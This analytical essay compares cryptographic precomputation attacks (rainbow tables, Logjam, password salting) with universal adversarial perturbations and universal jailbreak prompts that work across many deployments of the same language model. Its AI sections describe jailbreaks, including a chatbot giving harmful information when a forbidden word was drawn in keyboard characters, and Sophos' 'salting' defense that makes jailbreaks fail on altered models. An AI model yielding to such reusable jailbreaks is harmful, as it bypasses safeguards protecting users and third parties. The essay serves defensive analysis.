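# Rainbow tables and Logjam as models for universal perturbations and shared jailbreak prompts

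## Attacks that are prepared once and used many times

In a precomputation attack on a computer system, the attacker does the most demanding part of the work before knowing the target, then reuses the result against many targets. The two best-known examples come from cryptography. Rainbow tables let an attacker recover passwords from the scrambled form in which computers store them. The Logjam computation of 2015 exploited the fact that hundreds of thousands of web servers would set up encrypted connections with the same prime number. Machine-learning researchers have found attacks that look rather similar: a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel most photographs, and single passages of text that get a chatbot to answer many different requests it should refuse.

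Cryptographers know a lot about stopping precomputation. If reusable attacks on AI models resemble precomputation more than superficially, some of that knowledge should apply to AI models, and at least one security company has already tried to apply it. Judging that attempt requires knowing what attackers in each field are trying to break and how the work of an attack adds up.

### Password hashes and key exchanges

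If a system stores its users' passwords, anyone who steals the list can log in as any user on it. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) describe a solution, which they trace to R. M. Needham. When a user picks a password, the computer calculates a function f of it and stores only the result. At each later login, it calculates f of whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief cannot log in by typing the stolen value, because the computer will apply f to that as well and the result will not match.

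This depends on f being hard to invert. Diffie and Hellman call f a one-way function if f(x) is easy to compute for any x, but for almost every output y it is infeasible to find any x with f(x) = y. They had in mind a function that takes about a million instructions to compute (ten cents' worth of computing in 1976) and 10^30 or more to invert. Systems today use a hash function as f, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The stored string is called a password hash.

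Diffie and Hellman assume that everyone knows the function f, which is sensible because a secret stored in every copy of a program does not stay secret for long. But *T/Key* (2017), a paper on one-time login codes, points out that because real systems use a fixed, published function such as SHA-256, an attacker can query it before receiving any challenge and store what might be useful later. This early work is especially useful against passwords, because people choose from a fairly small stock of them. *Passwords* (2020) describes an attacker who hashes millions of common passwords in advance, then steals a database and looks up its entries. A rainbow table is a way of storing such work in much less space. The usual protection is a salt, a random value, different for each user, that the system hashes together with the password. The US standards institute NIST now requires one in its *Authenticator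 and Verifier Requirements*.

The other cryptographic target is a key exchange. Two people who have never met want to agree on a secret number, from which they can derive an encryption key, while an eavesdropper hears every message. Diffie and Hellman's solution takes four lines. They wrote q and α where most later authors write p and g:

1. Alice and Bob agree, in public, on a large prime p and a number g.
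2. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder on dividing g^a by p.
3. Bob picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p.
4. Alice raises Bob's number to the power a, Bob raises Alice's to the power b, and both arrive at g^(ab) mod p.

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, Alice sends 4 and Bob sends 10. Alice computes 10^4 mod 23, Bob computes 4^3 mod 23, and both get 18. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 10, and the best known way to get 18 from these is to recover one of the secret exponents. That exponent is a discrete logarithm, the x in y = g^x mod p. For p = 23, it can be found by hand in a few minutes. For a prime of 200 binary digits, Diffie and Hellman estimated that an honest user needs at most 400 multiplications and an attacker needs about 2^100 operations.

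That estimate assumed the algorithms of 1976, and better ones have since appeared. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues that announced Logjam, explains that most of the work in the best method depends on p alone. The number that the eavesdropper overheard is used only in the last stage. So p is a shared parameter, meaning a fixed, knowable quantity that many targets have in common and on which the advance work depends. For unsalted passwords, the shared parameter is the hash function.

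### What each target costs

Cryptographers divide a precomputation attack into an offline phase, the work done once in advance, and an online phase, the work done for each target. *Tight Characterizations for Preprocessing against Cryptographic Salting* (Dong, Liu and Wu, 2024) gives an extreme example. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash, and a good hash function makes one very hard to find. But an attacker who has found and stored a collision offline only has to look it up in the online phase.

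Call the one-time cost of the offline phase P, the number of targets n, and the cost of the online phase for a single target c. Then n targets cost P + nc altogether, and the amortized cost, meaning the cost per target, is

P/n + c.

Suppose the preparation, P, takes 10,000 hours of computing and each target then takes one more hour, c. Attacking a single target takes 10,001 hours, so the preparation brings no benefit. The average falls to 101 hours per target with a hundred targets, 2 hours with ten thousand, and 1.01 hours with a million. As the number of targets, n, grows, the average time falls towards its lower limit, c. If an attack without preparation takes s hours per target, preparing saves time once n exceeds P/(s − c). If s were 5,001 hours, the saving would begin with the third target. In Logjam, a week of preparation on one 512-bit prime cut the time needed to break each key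 exchange to about a minute.

It is easy to get this sum wrong by leaving out P. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) complain that the standard formal definitions of security count the work of running an attack (c) but ignore the work of finding it (P). Cryptographers commonly assume that breaking AES-128, a widely used cipher, takes about 2^128 steps. Bernstein and Lange show that, by the standard definitions, there are attacks that take considerably fewer. They also say that users needn't worry, because constructing and using these attacks would take more work than the conventional 2^128.

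The opposite mistake is to calculate the attacker's work only for n = 1. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, finds this mistake throughout the literature on key sizes, where people report the work needed to break one key as though breaking a million keys would take a million times as much.

P/n + c is the work per attempt, but attempts can fail. If a share r of them succeed, the work per success is (P/n + c)/r. For a key exchange that uses a prime the attacker has already prepared for, r is close to 1. For attacks on AI models, r is the attack success rate, the share of attempts on a stated test set in which the adversarial input works, and it can be much lower.

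### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A typical example is a photograph that an image classifier labels differently after changes too slight for a person to notice. Visible changes can also work. Researchers misled a classifier of road signs with a few black and white stickers.

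An attacker with a full copy of the model normally makes such an image by computing how the model's output responds to each pixel, then adjusting the pixels to push the image towards a wrong label while keeping the total change small. An attacker without a copy can send images to the model and learn from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods of this kind usually need fewer than a thousand queries. Either way, the change is computed for one image, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues observe in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that the attacker has to solve a new optimization problem for the next one.

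Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this by computing a universal adversarial perturbation, one small change that makes a classifier err on most images to which it is added. All the optimization happens beforehand, on a sample of images. Attacking a new image then only requires adding one array of numbers to another, so c is almost zero. Vassilev and colleagues use a more general term, functional attack, for any attack optimized for a whole set of data rather than for each item separately.

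A jailbreak is the corresponding attack on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack in which the person typing the prompts tries to get round restrictions on what the model will produce. The change to the prompt need not be small. In one of their examples, a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but supplied the harmful information when the attacker drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A universal jailbreak prompt is one text or template that makes a model comply with many different requests it should refuse.

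### Four situations that look alike

People describe several different things as preparing an attack once and using it many times, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

Precomputation in the strict sense takes place before the attacker has any target. Besides reducing the work per target, it makes the attack itself faster. With a table ready, the attacker in *Passwords* can look up the stolen entries at once, quite possibly before anyone has noticed the theft. If the database has long random salts, the attacker can't start most of the work until after the theft.

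In a batch attack, by contrast, the attacker already holds many targets and works on them together. Karakuzu Aslan, Pünter and Dörr (2026), in *BF²*, built a recent example. Their system generates a candidate password, hashes it, and checks the result against a large set of leaked hashes in one go, at 1.6 billion hashes a second on a circuit board that costs $199. It needs no precomputed table of passwords, and yet one piece of work serves every hash on the list. The savings in a batch can be very large. Bernstein gives the case of 160-bit elliptic-curve keys, where breaking one takes about 2^80 operations and breaking a million takes about 2^90 in total, or 2^70 each, roughly a thousandth of the price. (The cost per key there falls with the square root of n, so P/n + c does not describe it.)

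The same problem may be open to both precomputation and batching. In 1993 Don Coppersmith proposed a form of precomputation called a factorization factory, a long calculation that depends only on the rough size of the numbers to be factored and that an attacker could reuse for any of them. When Bernstein and Lange analysed the attack on a realistic model of hardware, in which accessing a very large memory takes substantial resources, they dropped the factory and processed a large batch of numbers together. Ruling out precomputation therefore does not rule out efficient attacks on many targets.

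The remaining two situations concern what changes from one use of an adversarial input to the next. In reuse across inputs, the model stays the same and the images or requests vary, as when a universal perturbation is tried on thousands of photographs with the same classifier. This is the closest machine learning equivalent to the password table, which is used on many hashes produced by the same hash function.

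In reuse across models, an attacker builds an input on one model and tries it on another. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer. Transfer is useful to an attacker who cannot see inside the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe the usual method as training a substitute model, building the attack on it, and sending the result to the real one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their perturbations across images and across networks and called them "doubly universal" to some extent, since they worked less well on networks other than the one they were made for. The cryptographic cases have no real counterpart to transfer, because a rainbow table works only for the hash function it was built for, and Logjam's precomputation only for a single prime.

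### The Sophos analogy

The comparison between jailbreaks and rainbow tables comes from *Locking it down*, a post by Tamás Vörös (2025) for the security company Sophos. Vörös observes that many organizations deploy the same few families of language models with very little customization. A jailbreak that works on one product might therefore work on every other product built on the same model. Vörös writes that attackers can have jailbreaks "precomputed once and reused across many deployments", and that this mirrors the rainbow table attack on passwords. The post follows a talk, "LLM Salting: From Rainbow Tables to Jailbreaks", scheduled for 22 October 2025 at the CAMLIS security conference. Sophos' advance notice of the talk, *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025), uses slightly weaker wording, describing the situation as "similar to" the rainbow table attack.

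In this analogy, the common model is the shared parameter, the jailbreak is the stored result, and each product built on the model is a target. A salt makes a precomputed password table useless, and by the same reasoning a small alteration to each copy of a model might make a stock of jailbreaks useless. In Vörös's experiments with two small open models, nearly all of the old jailbreaks failed on the altered copies.

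This analogy still needs testing. "Deployments" covers both products that run the identical model behind different instructions, where the attacker is mostly reusing an input on one model, and products whose makers have retrained the model, where the attack has to transfer. A long random salt forces the password attacker to restart the search for every user. Sophos likewise expects its alteration to force attackers to recompute their jailbreaks for each copy, but the post doesn't report how much computation that would take. If a new jailbreak takes little computation, the attacker loses little by discarding the old ones.

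## Inverting a hash with stored chains

Suppose an attacker knows that the input behind a stolen hash is one of N candidates, for example the strings of up to seven letters and digits. In an exhaustive search, the attacker hashes one candidate after another until the result matches. This takes up to N operations and almost no memory, but the attacker has to start again for the next hash. The attacker can instead hash every candidate in advance and keep the results in a sorted table. Each target, which in this section means one hash, then takes a single lookup, but the table needs N rows.

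Cryptographers write T for the number of operations per target and M for the number of stored rows. Exhaustive search has T = N and M close to zero, while a full lookup table has T = 1 and M = N. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) gave the first general method between the two, called a time-memory tradeoff. It stores part of an exhaustive search to make later searches faster.

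Hellman's main example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys. The attacker knows a text and its encryption, and wants the key. DES has about 7 × 10^16 keys, so a full lookup table would fill roughly a billion gigabytes. The method works on any one-way function, and encrypting a fixed text under a key k is one such function of k. Below, h stands for the one-way function and "key" means any possible input to it, including a password.

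### Chains of keys

Besides h, the method needs a reduction function R, which maps a hash to a key. R can be any quick rule whose output is a valid key, and that key will almost never be the one that produced the hash. DES turns a 56-bit key into a 64-bit ciphertext, so Hellman's R could drop the last 8 bits. For passwords, R has to turn a hash into a string from the attacker's list of candidates.

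By applying h and R in turn, the attacker can hop from key to key. Write f(k) = R(h(k)) for one hop. The offline phase goes as follows:

1. Choose m starting keys at random.
2. From each one, make t hops. This gives a chain of t keys and, after the last hop, an endpoint.
3. Store the starting key and the endpoint of each chain, discard everything in between, and sort the pairs by endpoint.

In the online phase the attacker has a hash y and wants the key behind it:

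1. Compute R(y) and look for it among the endpoints.
2. If it is there, the wanted key should be the last one before that endpoint. The attacker discarded that key, but can regenerate the chain from its starting key and read it off.
3. If it is not there, apply f and look again. A match now would put the wanted key one place earlier in its chain. Continue for up to t places.

If the key that produces y lies anywhere on a stored chain, the walk from y follows the rest of that chain to its endpoint. One stored pair therefore replaces t rows of a full table. If all the keys in the chains are different, m pairs cover mt keys, and a search takes about t operations. An exhaustive search of t operations would try only t keys, and a lookup table with m rows would contain only m.

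### Merges and false alarms

Merges prevent an attacker from putting all N keys into a single table with very long chains. Since f sometimes sends two different keys to the same next key, two chains can merge, and from that point on they are identical. The attacker has then stored two pairs for chains that cover many of the same keys.

Barkan, Biham and Shamir, in *Rigorous Bounds on Cryptanalytic Time/Memory Tradeoffs*, explain how soon this becomes a problem. Suppose the table already covers N/t different keys. A new chain has t keys, and each has a chance of 1/t of being one that the table already covers, so the new chain will probably merge with an old one. Adding more chains beyond this point brings less and less. The table therefore reaches its useful size when mt = N/t, or

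mt² = N.

Hellman calculated that at that size, about 80% of the entries in the table are distinct. But the table covers only about one key in t. The solution is to build about t tables, each with its own reduction function R. The same key may appear in two tables, but the next hop uses a different R in each, so the two chains diverge again. Hellman thought that even small changes to R would be enough, such as selecting a different 56 of the 64 ciphertext bits.

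Merges also cause false alarms in the online phase. The walk from y can run into a stored chain that doesn't contain the wanted key and follow it to its endpoint. The attacker sees a match and regenerates the chain, but doesn't find the key. Hellman estimated that false alarms would add at most 50% to the work. Avoine, Junod and Oechslin (2005), in *Time-Memory Trade-Offs*, put the figure at 125% for the Windows passwords described below. Their figure is higher because Hellman overestimated the work required without false alarms, which he used as the baseline.

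### The tradeoff curve

With t tables of m chains each, and each chain t hops long, the totals are easy to work out if one ignores false alarms and small constant factors:

- The memory is M = mt pairs.
- The online time is T = t², since the attacker may have to walk t hops in each of t tables.
- The precomputation takes t × m × t = mt² = N operations, about as many as one exhaustive search.

Squaring the memory gives M² = m²t², and multiplying by T gives TM² = m²t⁴ = (mt²)². Since mt² = N,

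TM² = N².

Doubling the memory therefore cuts the online time to a quarter. Setting T equal to M gives T³ = N², so both are N^(2/3). For DES this is about 2^37, and Hellman compares breaking the cipher this way to an exhaustive search on a 38-bit key.

The exponent is this high because chains merge. Hellman notes that if f ran through all N keys in a single cycle, chains could never merge, and the attacker could space the starting keys evenly around the cycle. Both T and M would then be only N^(1/2). But a good cipher or hash function looks random, so it does not form such a cycle.

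T does not include the N operations of the offline phase. Hellman leaves them out because the attacker can do them at leisure. To check that they would be feasible, he designed a machine with about $4 million worth of parts. It would need a little over a year for the precomputation, and would then recover 100 DES keys a day. Over five years of use, the hardware would cost about $25 per key. Allowing for other costs and for cheaper parts, he took $10 per key as a rough figure, against an estimated $5,000 by exhaustive search. Hellman warns that the attacker needs enough problems to keep the machine busy to get this saving.

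### Distinguished points

Counting only operations leaves out the time spent on table lookups. In Hellman's method the attacker consults the table after every hop, so a search takes about as many lookups as hops. A lookup can take far longer than a hop when the tables are on a disk, or on the magnetic tapes that Hellman had in mind.

By 1982 Ronald Rivest had suggested ending each chain at the first key that passes a simple test, such as having its first ten bits equal to zero, instead of making every chain the same length. Such a key is called a distinguished point. Only a distinguished point can be an endpoint, so in the online phase the attacker doesn't need to consult the table before reaching one, and makes about one lookup per table instead of t. Merges are also easy to detect, because two chains that merge will stop at the same distinguished point.

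The drawback is that the chains now vary in length. A long chain has more opportunities to merge than a short one, so merges occur mostly among the chains that cover the most keys. The cryptographer Philippe Oechslin generated 16 million chains with an average length of 4,666, then kept only the longest chain from each merge. Only 2% of the chains were left, and their average length was 386.

### A different reduction function in each column

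In *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (2003), Oechslin improved on Hellman's method by varying the reduction function within a table. Hellman had used one reduction function throughout each table and a new one for the next table. If each chain is written as a row, the first keys form the first column, the second keys form the second column, and so on. Oechslin used a different reduction function for each column: R₁ for the first hop, R₂ for the second, and so on. He called the result a rainbow table, with each reduction function as a colour.

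Two chains in such a table merge only if they reach the same key in the same column. If one reaches it in column 3 and the other in column 8, the first continues with R₃ and the second with R₈, so they diverge. For chains of length t, about one collision in t causes a merge, so a single rainbow table can hold about t times as many chains as one of Hellman's tables before merges become a problem. One table of mt chains replaces t tables of m chains and uses the same memory.

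A small example shows how it works. Let the keys be the numbers from 0 to 99, let the hash be h(k) = k³ mod 101, and let the reduction functions be R_i(c) = (c + i) mod 100. Starting from key 5 and making three hops gives

5 → *24* → 25 → *71* → 73 → *66* → 69,

where the numbers in italics are hashes and the others are keys. The first hop uses R₁, which turns 24 into 25. The second uses R₂, which turns 71 into 73, and the third uses R₃, which turns 66 into 69. The attacker stores only the pair (5, 69).

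Later the attacker obtains the hash 71 and wants its key. The attacker doesn't know which column the key is in, so has to try them one by one, starting from the right:

- If the key were in the last column, R₃ would lead straight to the endpoint. R₃(71) = 74, and the table has no endpoint 74.
- If the key were one column earlier, the next hop would use R₂. R₂(71) = 73, then h(73) = 66, and R₃(66) = 69. This endpoint is in the table, next to the starting key 5.

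Now the attacker regenerates the chain from 5. The hash of 5 is 24, which R₁ turns into 25. The hash of 25 is 71, so the key is 25.

The same numbers show two chains meeting without merging. A chain that starts from 73 goes 73, 67, 88, 28, and the attacker stores it as (73, 28). Both chains contain the key 73. In the first chain it is in the third column, where R₃ leads on to 69, and in the second it is in the first column, where R₁ leads on to 67. Had the attacker used R₁ everywhere, every chain that reached 73 would have continued to 67. (The example is too tidy in one respect. This h gives each of the hundred keys a different hash, so no two chains can ever merge in the same column. With a real hash function they can.)

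Trying the columns one by one takes more work per table than in Hellman's method. There, a single walk checks every position, because the same f applies at each hop, and moving to an earlier position takes just one hop more. In a rainbow table, each guess at the column requires a fresh walk with a different series of reduction functions. The guess at the last column takes no hash computations, the next takes one, and the guess at the first column takes t − 1. The total is

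0 + 1 + 2 + … + (t − 1) = t(t − 1)/2,

or about t²/2. Since there is only one table to search, this is about half of the t² operations that Hellman's t tables require. The number of lookups falls from about t² to t, as with distinguished points, but every chain has the same length.

### Windows passwords in 13.6 seconds

Oechslin tested his tables on LanManager hashes, which Windows still supported in 2003 for compatibility with older software. These hashes were easy to attack because Windows cut a password of up to 14 characters into two halves of seven, changed all lower-case letters to capitals, and used each half as a DES key to encrypt a fixed text. An attacker could therefore work on each half separately. If the password contained only letters and digits, each half had at most 2^37 possible hashes, compared with about 2^83 for a hash of all 14 characters.

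In the first test, Oechslin compared one rainbow table of 38,223,872 chains, each of length 4,666, with 4,666 distinguished-point tables that had the same total number of chains and the same average chain length. He tried to crack 500 random passwords with each method on an ordinary workstation. For the second test, he built larger sets of tables that took up 1.4 gigabytes (two CD-ROMs) and were designed to recover 99.9% of alphanumeric passwords.

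| | Distinguished points | Rainbow tables |
|---|---|---|
| First test: passwords found | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| First test: hash computations per password | 67.2 million | 9.3 million |
| First test: false alarms per password | 5,792 | 2,271 |
| First test: time per password | 96.1 s | 12.9 s |
| Second test: passwords found | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Second test: time per password | 101.4 s | 13.6 s |

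The rainbow table needed about a seventh of the hash computations, although the argument above implies only a reduction to half. Oechslin attributes the rest of the saving to false alarms, which were more frequent with distinguished points and took longer to rule out. The attacker has to regenerate the whole chain when chain lengths vary, but can stop early when all chains have the same length, because the position where the key should be is known.

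The second test also shows that fewer hash computations don't always make a search faster. The larger set consisted of five rainbow tables. Searching all five together required 7.4 million hash computations per password, against 11.8 million when Oechslin searched them one after another, but it took 66 seconds instead of 13.6. The workstation had 500 megabytes of memory, so with all five tables in use it was constantly fetching data from the disk.

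The tables begin to save work overall after about twenty passwords. The workstation computed about 700,000 hashes a second, and Avoine and colleagues put the number of candidates at 8.06 × 10^10, so an exhaustive search for one password would have taken up to 32 hours, or about 16 on average. The offline phase took about ten times as much work as hashing every candidate once, which would be around two weeks on the same machine.

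An attacker who already held a million LanManager hashes would do better with a batch attack, which would take a tenth of the work the tables required. Tables are better when the hashes arrive over months or years, or when several attackers share the tables.

### Coverage without a target

An attacker can work out how many passwords a rainbow table will recover before seeing a single hash. Oechslin's formula for this takes the columns one at a time. The first column contains m₁ = m different keys. One hop scatters them at random over the N possible keys, and since some of them land on the same key, the second column contains slightly fewer different ones. In general, a column with m_i different keys leads to one with

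m_(i+1) = N(1 − e^(−m_i/N)).

A given key is missing from column i with probability 1 − m_i/N. It is missing from the table only if it is missing from every column, so the coverage is

1 − (1 − m₁/N)(1 − m₂/N) … (1 − m_t/N).

For the table in the first test, the formula gives 77.5%, and Oechslin measured 78.8%. With only 500 passwords, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A table of this kind misses about a quarter of the candidates, so five tables with independent reduction functions should all miss a given candidate about once in a thousand times. The 99.9% for the full set comes from this calculation. The test's 500 successes out of 500 agree with that figure, but 500 trials are too few to establish it.

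Hellman had made a similar check in 1980, on a version of DES reduced to 10-bit keys. From the coverage of each of 20 small tables, he predicted that together they would cover 80.7% of the keys, and they covered 81.3%. The theory behind such predictions has a gap, because it treats functions built from the same h as independent. Barkan and colleagues call this assumption unjustifiable in Hellman's case, but add that simulations confirmed his success rate of about 55% for t tables of the standard size. Naor and Sieradzki (2026), in *Prism Tables*, closed the gap for rainbow tables by choosing the reduction functions at random from a suitable family and storing their descriptions with the chains. Their guarantee holds for any function h, including irregular ones.

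So in the expression (P/n + c)/r for the work per success, the attacker can calculate P, c and r in advance, and can also choose r. Using more tables raises the success rate and adds a known amount of work. Oechslin estimated that accepting a 90% success rate instead of 99.9% would have reduced the precomputation from the equivalent of ten full passes through the candidates to three. But Avoine and colleagues calculated that a single rainbow table without merges can cover at most about 86% of the keys, whatever the value of N.

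All these figures apply only to the candidate passwords for which the attacker built the tables. Oechslin's set did not include passwords with an exclamation mark, so his tables could not have found them.

### Limits on improvement

Rainbow tables changed only the constant in Hellman's tradeoff, so T still falls with the square of M. Barkan and colleagues doubt that even the constant improved. They point out that the starting keys of Hellman's chains take half as many bits to store, so his method fits about twice as many chains into the same space. By the tradeoff curve, doubling the memory cuts the time to a quarter, which outweighs Oechslin's factor of two. Their comparison leaves out false alarms. Avoine and colleagues included them and found that rainbow tables need fewer hash computations when the success rate is above 80%, while below this Hellman's tables do slightly better but need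 t times as many lookups. In practice the lookups probably matter more than the factor of two.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether arranging the chains differently could improve on the curve. When a target arrives, the attacker doesn't know which table its key is in (with Hellman's method) or which column (with a rainbow table). They called this the hidden state and observed that the attacker spends almost the whole online phase on wrong guesses about it. They proved that if the hidden state can take S values, M chains can cover at most √(SNM) keys, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the attacker has unlimited precomputation time and picks the best starting keys.

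The consequence for T is easiest to see in rough form. To cover half of the N keys, S must be at least about N/M. The chains must also be about N/M long, since there are only M of them. An attacker who tries every value of the hidden state, and follows each wrong guess to the end of a chain, therefore makes about (N/M) × (N/M) hops, and this is Hellman's curve again. The careful version of the argument gives

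T ≥ N²/(1024 M² ln N).

No method of this type can improve on the existing ones by more than a logarithmic factor. This result describes how the work grows with N and M, but it gives only a loose limit for a particular N. With the 8.06 × 10^10 candidates of the Windows experiment, 1024 ln N is about 26,000, so the inequality alone would permit tables thousands of times faster than Oechslin's. Barkan and colleagues say that a tighter analysis would greatly reduce the 1024.

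The proof also assumes that the attacker follows every wrong guess to the end. Barkan and colleagues themselves described a way around this. The attacker generates far more chains than necessary and keeps only the unusually long ones, so a wrong guess usually reaches a distinguished point sooner than the stored chains do. In their experiments, this made the online phase two to seven times faster but required four to eighty times as much precomputation.

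In November 2026, Naor and Sieradzki added Bloom filters at regular intervals along a rainbow table. Each filter is a compact record of all the keys in its column. It accepts every key in the column and rejects any other key with probability at least one half. A walk that started from a wrong guess therefore rarely passes more than a few filters, and the attacker can abandon it early. For the same memory, this reduces the online time by a factor of log N, up to a constant, so TM² is about N²/log N. It is the first improvement on Hellman's curve for random functions, except for a special case with very short lookups. In tests with N between 2^20 and 2^32, rainbow tables of the same size needed between 1.92 and 2.95 times as many evaluations of the function as the new tables.

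Nobody knows whether an entirely different method could do much better. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that TM must be at least about N for every method, and this is still the best general lower bound (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2019, *The Function-Inversion Problem*). It would allow T and M both to be N^(1/2), while Hellman's method needs N^(2/3). For a 128-bit key, that is the difference between 2^64 and about 2^85. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) presents a method that matches Yao's bound, but only for very small T, where the stored data is not much smaller than a full lookup table.

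For a defender, the most useful quantity is N. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul point out that N counts the possible inputs, so a longer hash doesn't help if the candidates stay the same. With a thousand times as many candidates and the same attacker memory, the precomputation takes a thousand times as long and each search takes a million times as long. Naor and Sieradzki note that salts also make the offline phase harder, because each salt requires a separate table. They also mention that in January 2026 the security company Mandiant published rainbow tables for Net-NTLMv1, an old Windows login protocol whose 56-bit DES keys are the same size as those Hellman designed his machine for.

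## What a salt changes, and who gets to choose it

Without salts, the hash function is a shared parameter, so one rainbow table works against every stored password hash. Oechslin could have used the tables on his two CD-ROMs against any Windows computer that kept LanManager hashes. A salt prevents this by making the function different for each user.

### The 12-bit salt in Unix

Morris and Thompson (1979) described in *Password Security* how Unix salted passwords. When a user set a password, the system took a 12-bit salt from the computer's clock. It stored the salt next to the hash, where anyone could read it, and used it again at each login.

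Twelve bits allow K = 4,096 different salts. The hash of password x with salt a, written h_a(x), is in effect a different function for each salt, so a table for one salt doesn't help with the others. Morris and Thompson wanted to stop attackers from compiling a list of likely passwords with their hashes, which would let them crack a new password in milliseconds. With salts, an attacker would need 4,096 such lists. If each list takes P work to prepare, the amortized work per target rises from P/n + c to KP/n + c, and the attacker needs K times as many targets to bring it back to its previous level.

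Whether a factor of 4,096 is enough depends on the size of the original table. Manber (1994), in *A Simple Scheme to Make Passwords Based on One-Way Functions Much Harder*, estimated that a list of a million passwords took up less than 20 megabytes. A list for every salt would therefore need about 80 gigabytes, which he thought was getting close to feasible. If LanManager hashes had used a 12-bit salt, Oechslin's 1.4 gigabytes of tables would have become 5.7 terabytes, and his two weeks of computing would have become about 150 years. Someone with 300 such workstations could have finished in six months. But each additional bit of salt doubles both the storage and the work, so a longer salt makes such a project infeasible with almost no extra burden on the defender.

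Morris and Thompson also mention a coarser variation. The Unix program used each password as a key to encrypt the constant zero, and each installation could change that constant. Changing it would have stopped a table made for one site from working at another, but all the users at a site would still have shared one function.

### Guessing one user's password

A salt does not make any individual password harder to guess, because an attacker who steals the hash normally gets the salt too and can hash each guess with it. *Multi-Instance Security and its Application to Password-Based Cryptography* (Bellare, Ristenpart and Tessaro, 2012) describes the benefit in terms of many users. If passwords come from a dictionary of N words, recovering one takes up to N hash computations with or without a salt. Recovering the passwords of m users takes about N computations without salts and about mN if all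 the salts are different.

This matters because many passwords are weak. Morris and Thompson collected 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely, and 86% of them were short, simple strings or appeared in dictionaries or lists of names. A salt would not have protected any of these users from an attacker who targeted them individually.

A public salt stops an attacker from using the same guess against several users, but it doesn't slow down any single guess. To do that, Morris and Thompson ran a modified DES 25 times for each password. Some newer hash functions also require a lot of memory, although *Multi-Instance Unrecoverability of iMHF-Based Password Hashing* (Dodd, Farshim and colleagues, 2026) notes that weak passwords remain open to guessing even then. Manber suggested adding a second, secret salt that the system throws away after use. To check a login, the system would have to try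 every possible value of this salt, perhaps 100 to 1,000 of them, and the attacker would have to do the same for every guess.

### Many hashes in hand

An attacker who already holds many unsalted hashes can use a batch attack, which shares work between users without a table. Morris and Thompson observed that checking a hashed guess against a whole password file takes essentially no longer than checking it against one entry. A 2012 presentation by the security project Openwall pointed out that a batch attack may be faster than using rainbow tables, which require extra processing for each hash.

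Oechslin's figures show roughly how many hashes an attacker must hold before exhaustive search becomes faster than using rainbow tables. His workstation needed 32 hours to hash every candidate, and his tables could process about 8,500 passwords in that time. An attacker with more hashes than that would do better to search exhaustively, even if someone else had supplied the tables. *Password Hashing and Preprocessing* (Farshim and Tessaro, 2021) studies this comparison in general. Without salts, one exhaustive pass of N computations recovers essentially any number of passwords, while the work of using a table grows in proportion to the number of passwords, because the computation for one does not help with the next.

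Salts also stop this kind of batch attack if few users share the same salt. Manber gives the example of a file with 500 users. Without salts, the attacker hashes each guess once. With 12-bit salts, the attacker hashes it nearly 500 times (471 on average, since a few users will have the same salt by chance). But a collection of 100,000 hashes would almost certainly include all 4,096 possible salts, with about 24 users to each. The attacker would then hash each guess 4,096 times instead of 100,000. Salts should therefore be long enough that they rarely repeat among all the hashes an attacker might collect.

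### Advice spread thin

One table per salt is the obvious way to attack salted hashes in advance. Perhaps a cleverer attacker could store something that helps with many salts at once. In 2017, Dodis, Guo and Katz, in *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, pointed out that although salts may seem an obvious defence against rainbow tables, it was not at all clear how much security they added. They answered the question in a model known as the random-oracle model with auxiliary input. It treats the hash function as a huge table of random values, and the attack has three steps:

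1. In the offline phase, the attacker can study the whole function with unlimited computing power, but can keep only S bits of information about it. Cryptographers call these bits the advice.
2. The attacker receives a random salt, together with the hash of a random secret under that salt.
3. In the online phase, the attacker can compute the hash function T times and has to find the secret.

If there are N possible secrets and K salts, the attacker's probability of success is at most about

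T/N + ST/(KN),

apart from constants and a factor of log N in the first term. The first term is the chance of finding the secret with T guesses and no advice. The second is the most that the advice can add. Without a salt, K is 1, so the second term can be S times as large as the first. Once K is at least S, the second term is no larger than the first, and the advice makes little difference.

Dodis and colleagues conclude that a salt as long as the secret is enough. If both have n bits, N and K are both 2^n, and the bound becomes O(T/2^n), the same as for an attacker with no advice, assuming the advice has no more than 2^n bits. They also found that the obvious attack, which builds K rainbow tables with 1/K of the storage each, matches the bound when ST² is less than KN. At least in that range, no other use of the storage can do much better.

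Dong and colleagues proved in 2024 that something similar holds for any task an attacker might attempt, including finding collisions. Suppose an attacker without advice succeeds with probability at most ε. With S bits of advice and K salts, the probability is at most

2ε + 2S/K.

Dong and colleagues say the salts dilute the power of the advice, and their proof makes this precise. Suppose an attacker with S bits of advice succeeds with probability p on a random salt. If this attacker tries S random salts in separate rounds, using the same advice each time, the chance of winning every round is at least p^S. S coin flips match the right advice with probability 1/2^S, so an attacker who uses them in place of the advice wins every round with probability at least (p/2)^S. But without advice, the chance of winning a round is at most about ε, plus at most S/K in case its salt has already come up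 in another round. So p/2 can be at most about ε + S/K, which gives the bound. The difficult step is showing that one round cannot help the attacker win another in some unexpected way, which Dong and colleagues do by using the fact that the attacker carries no memory between rounds.

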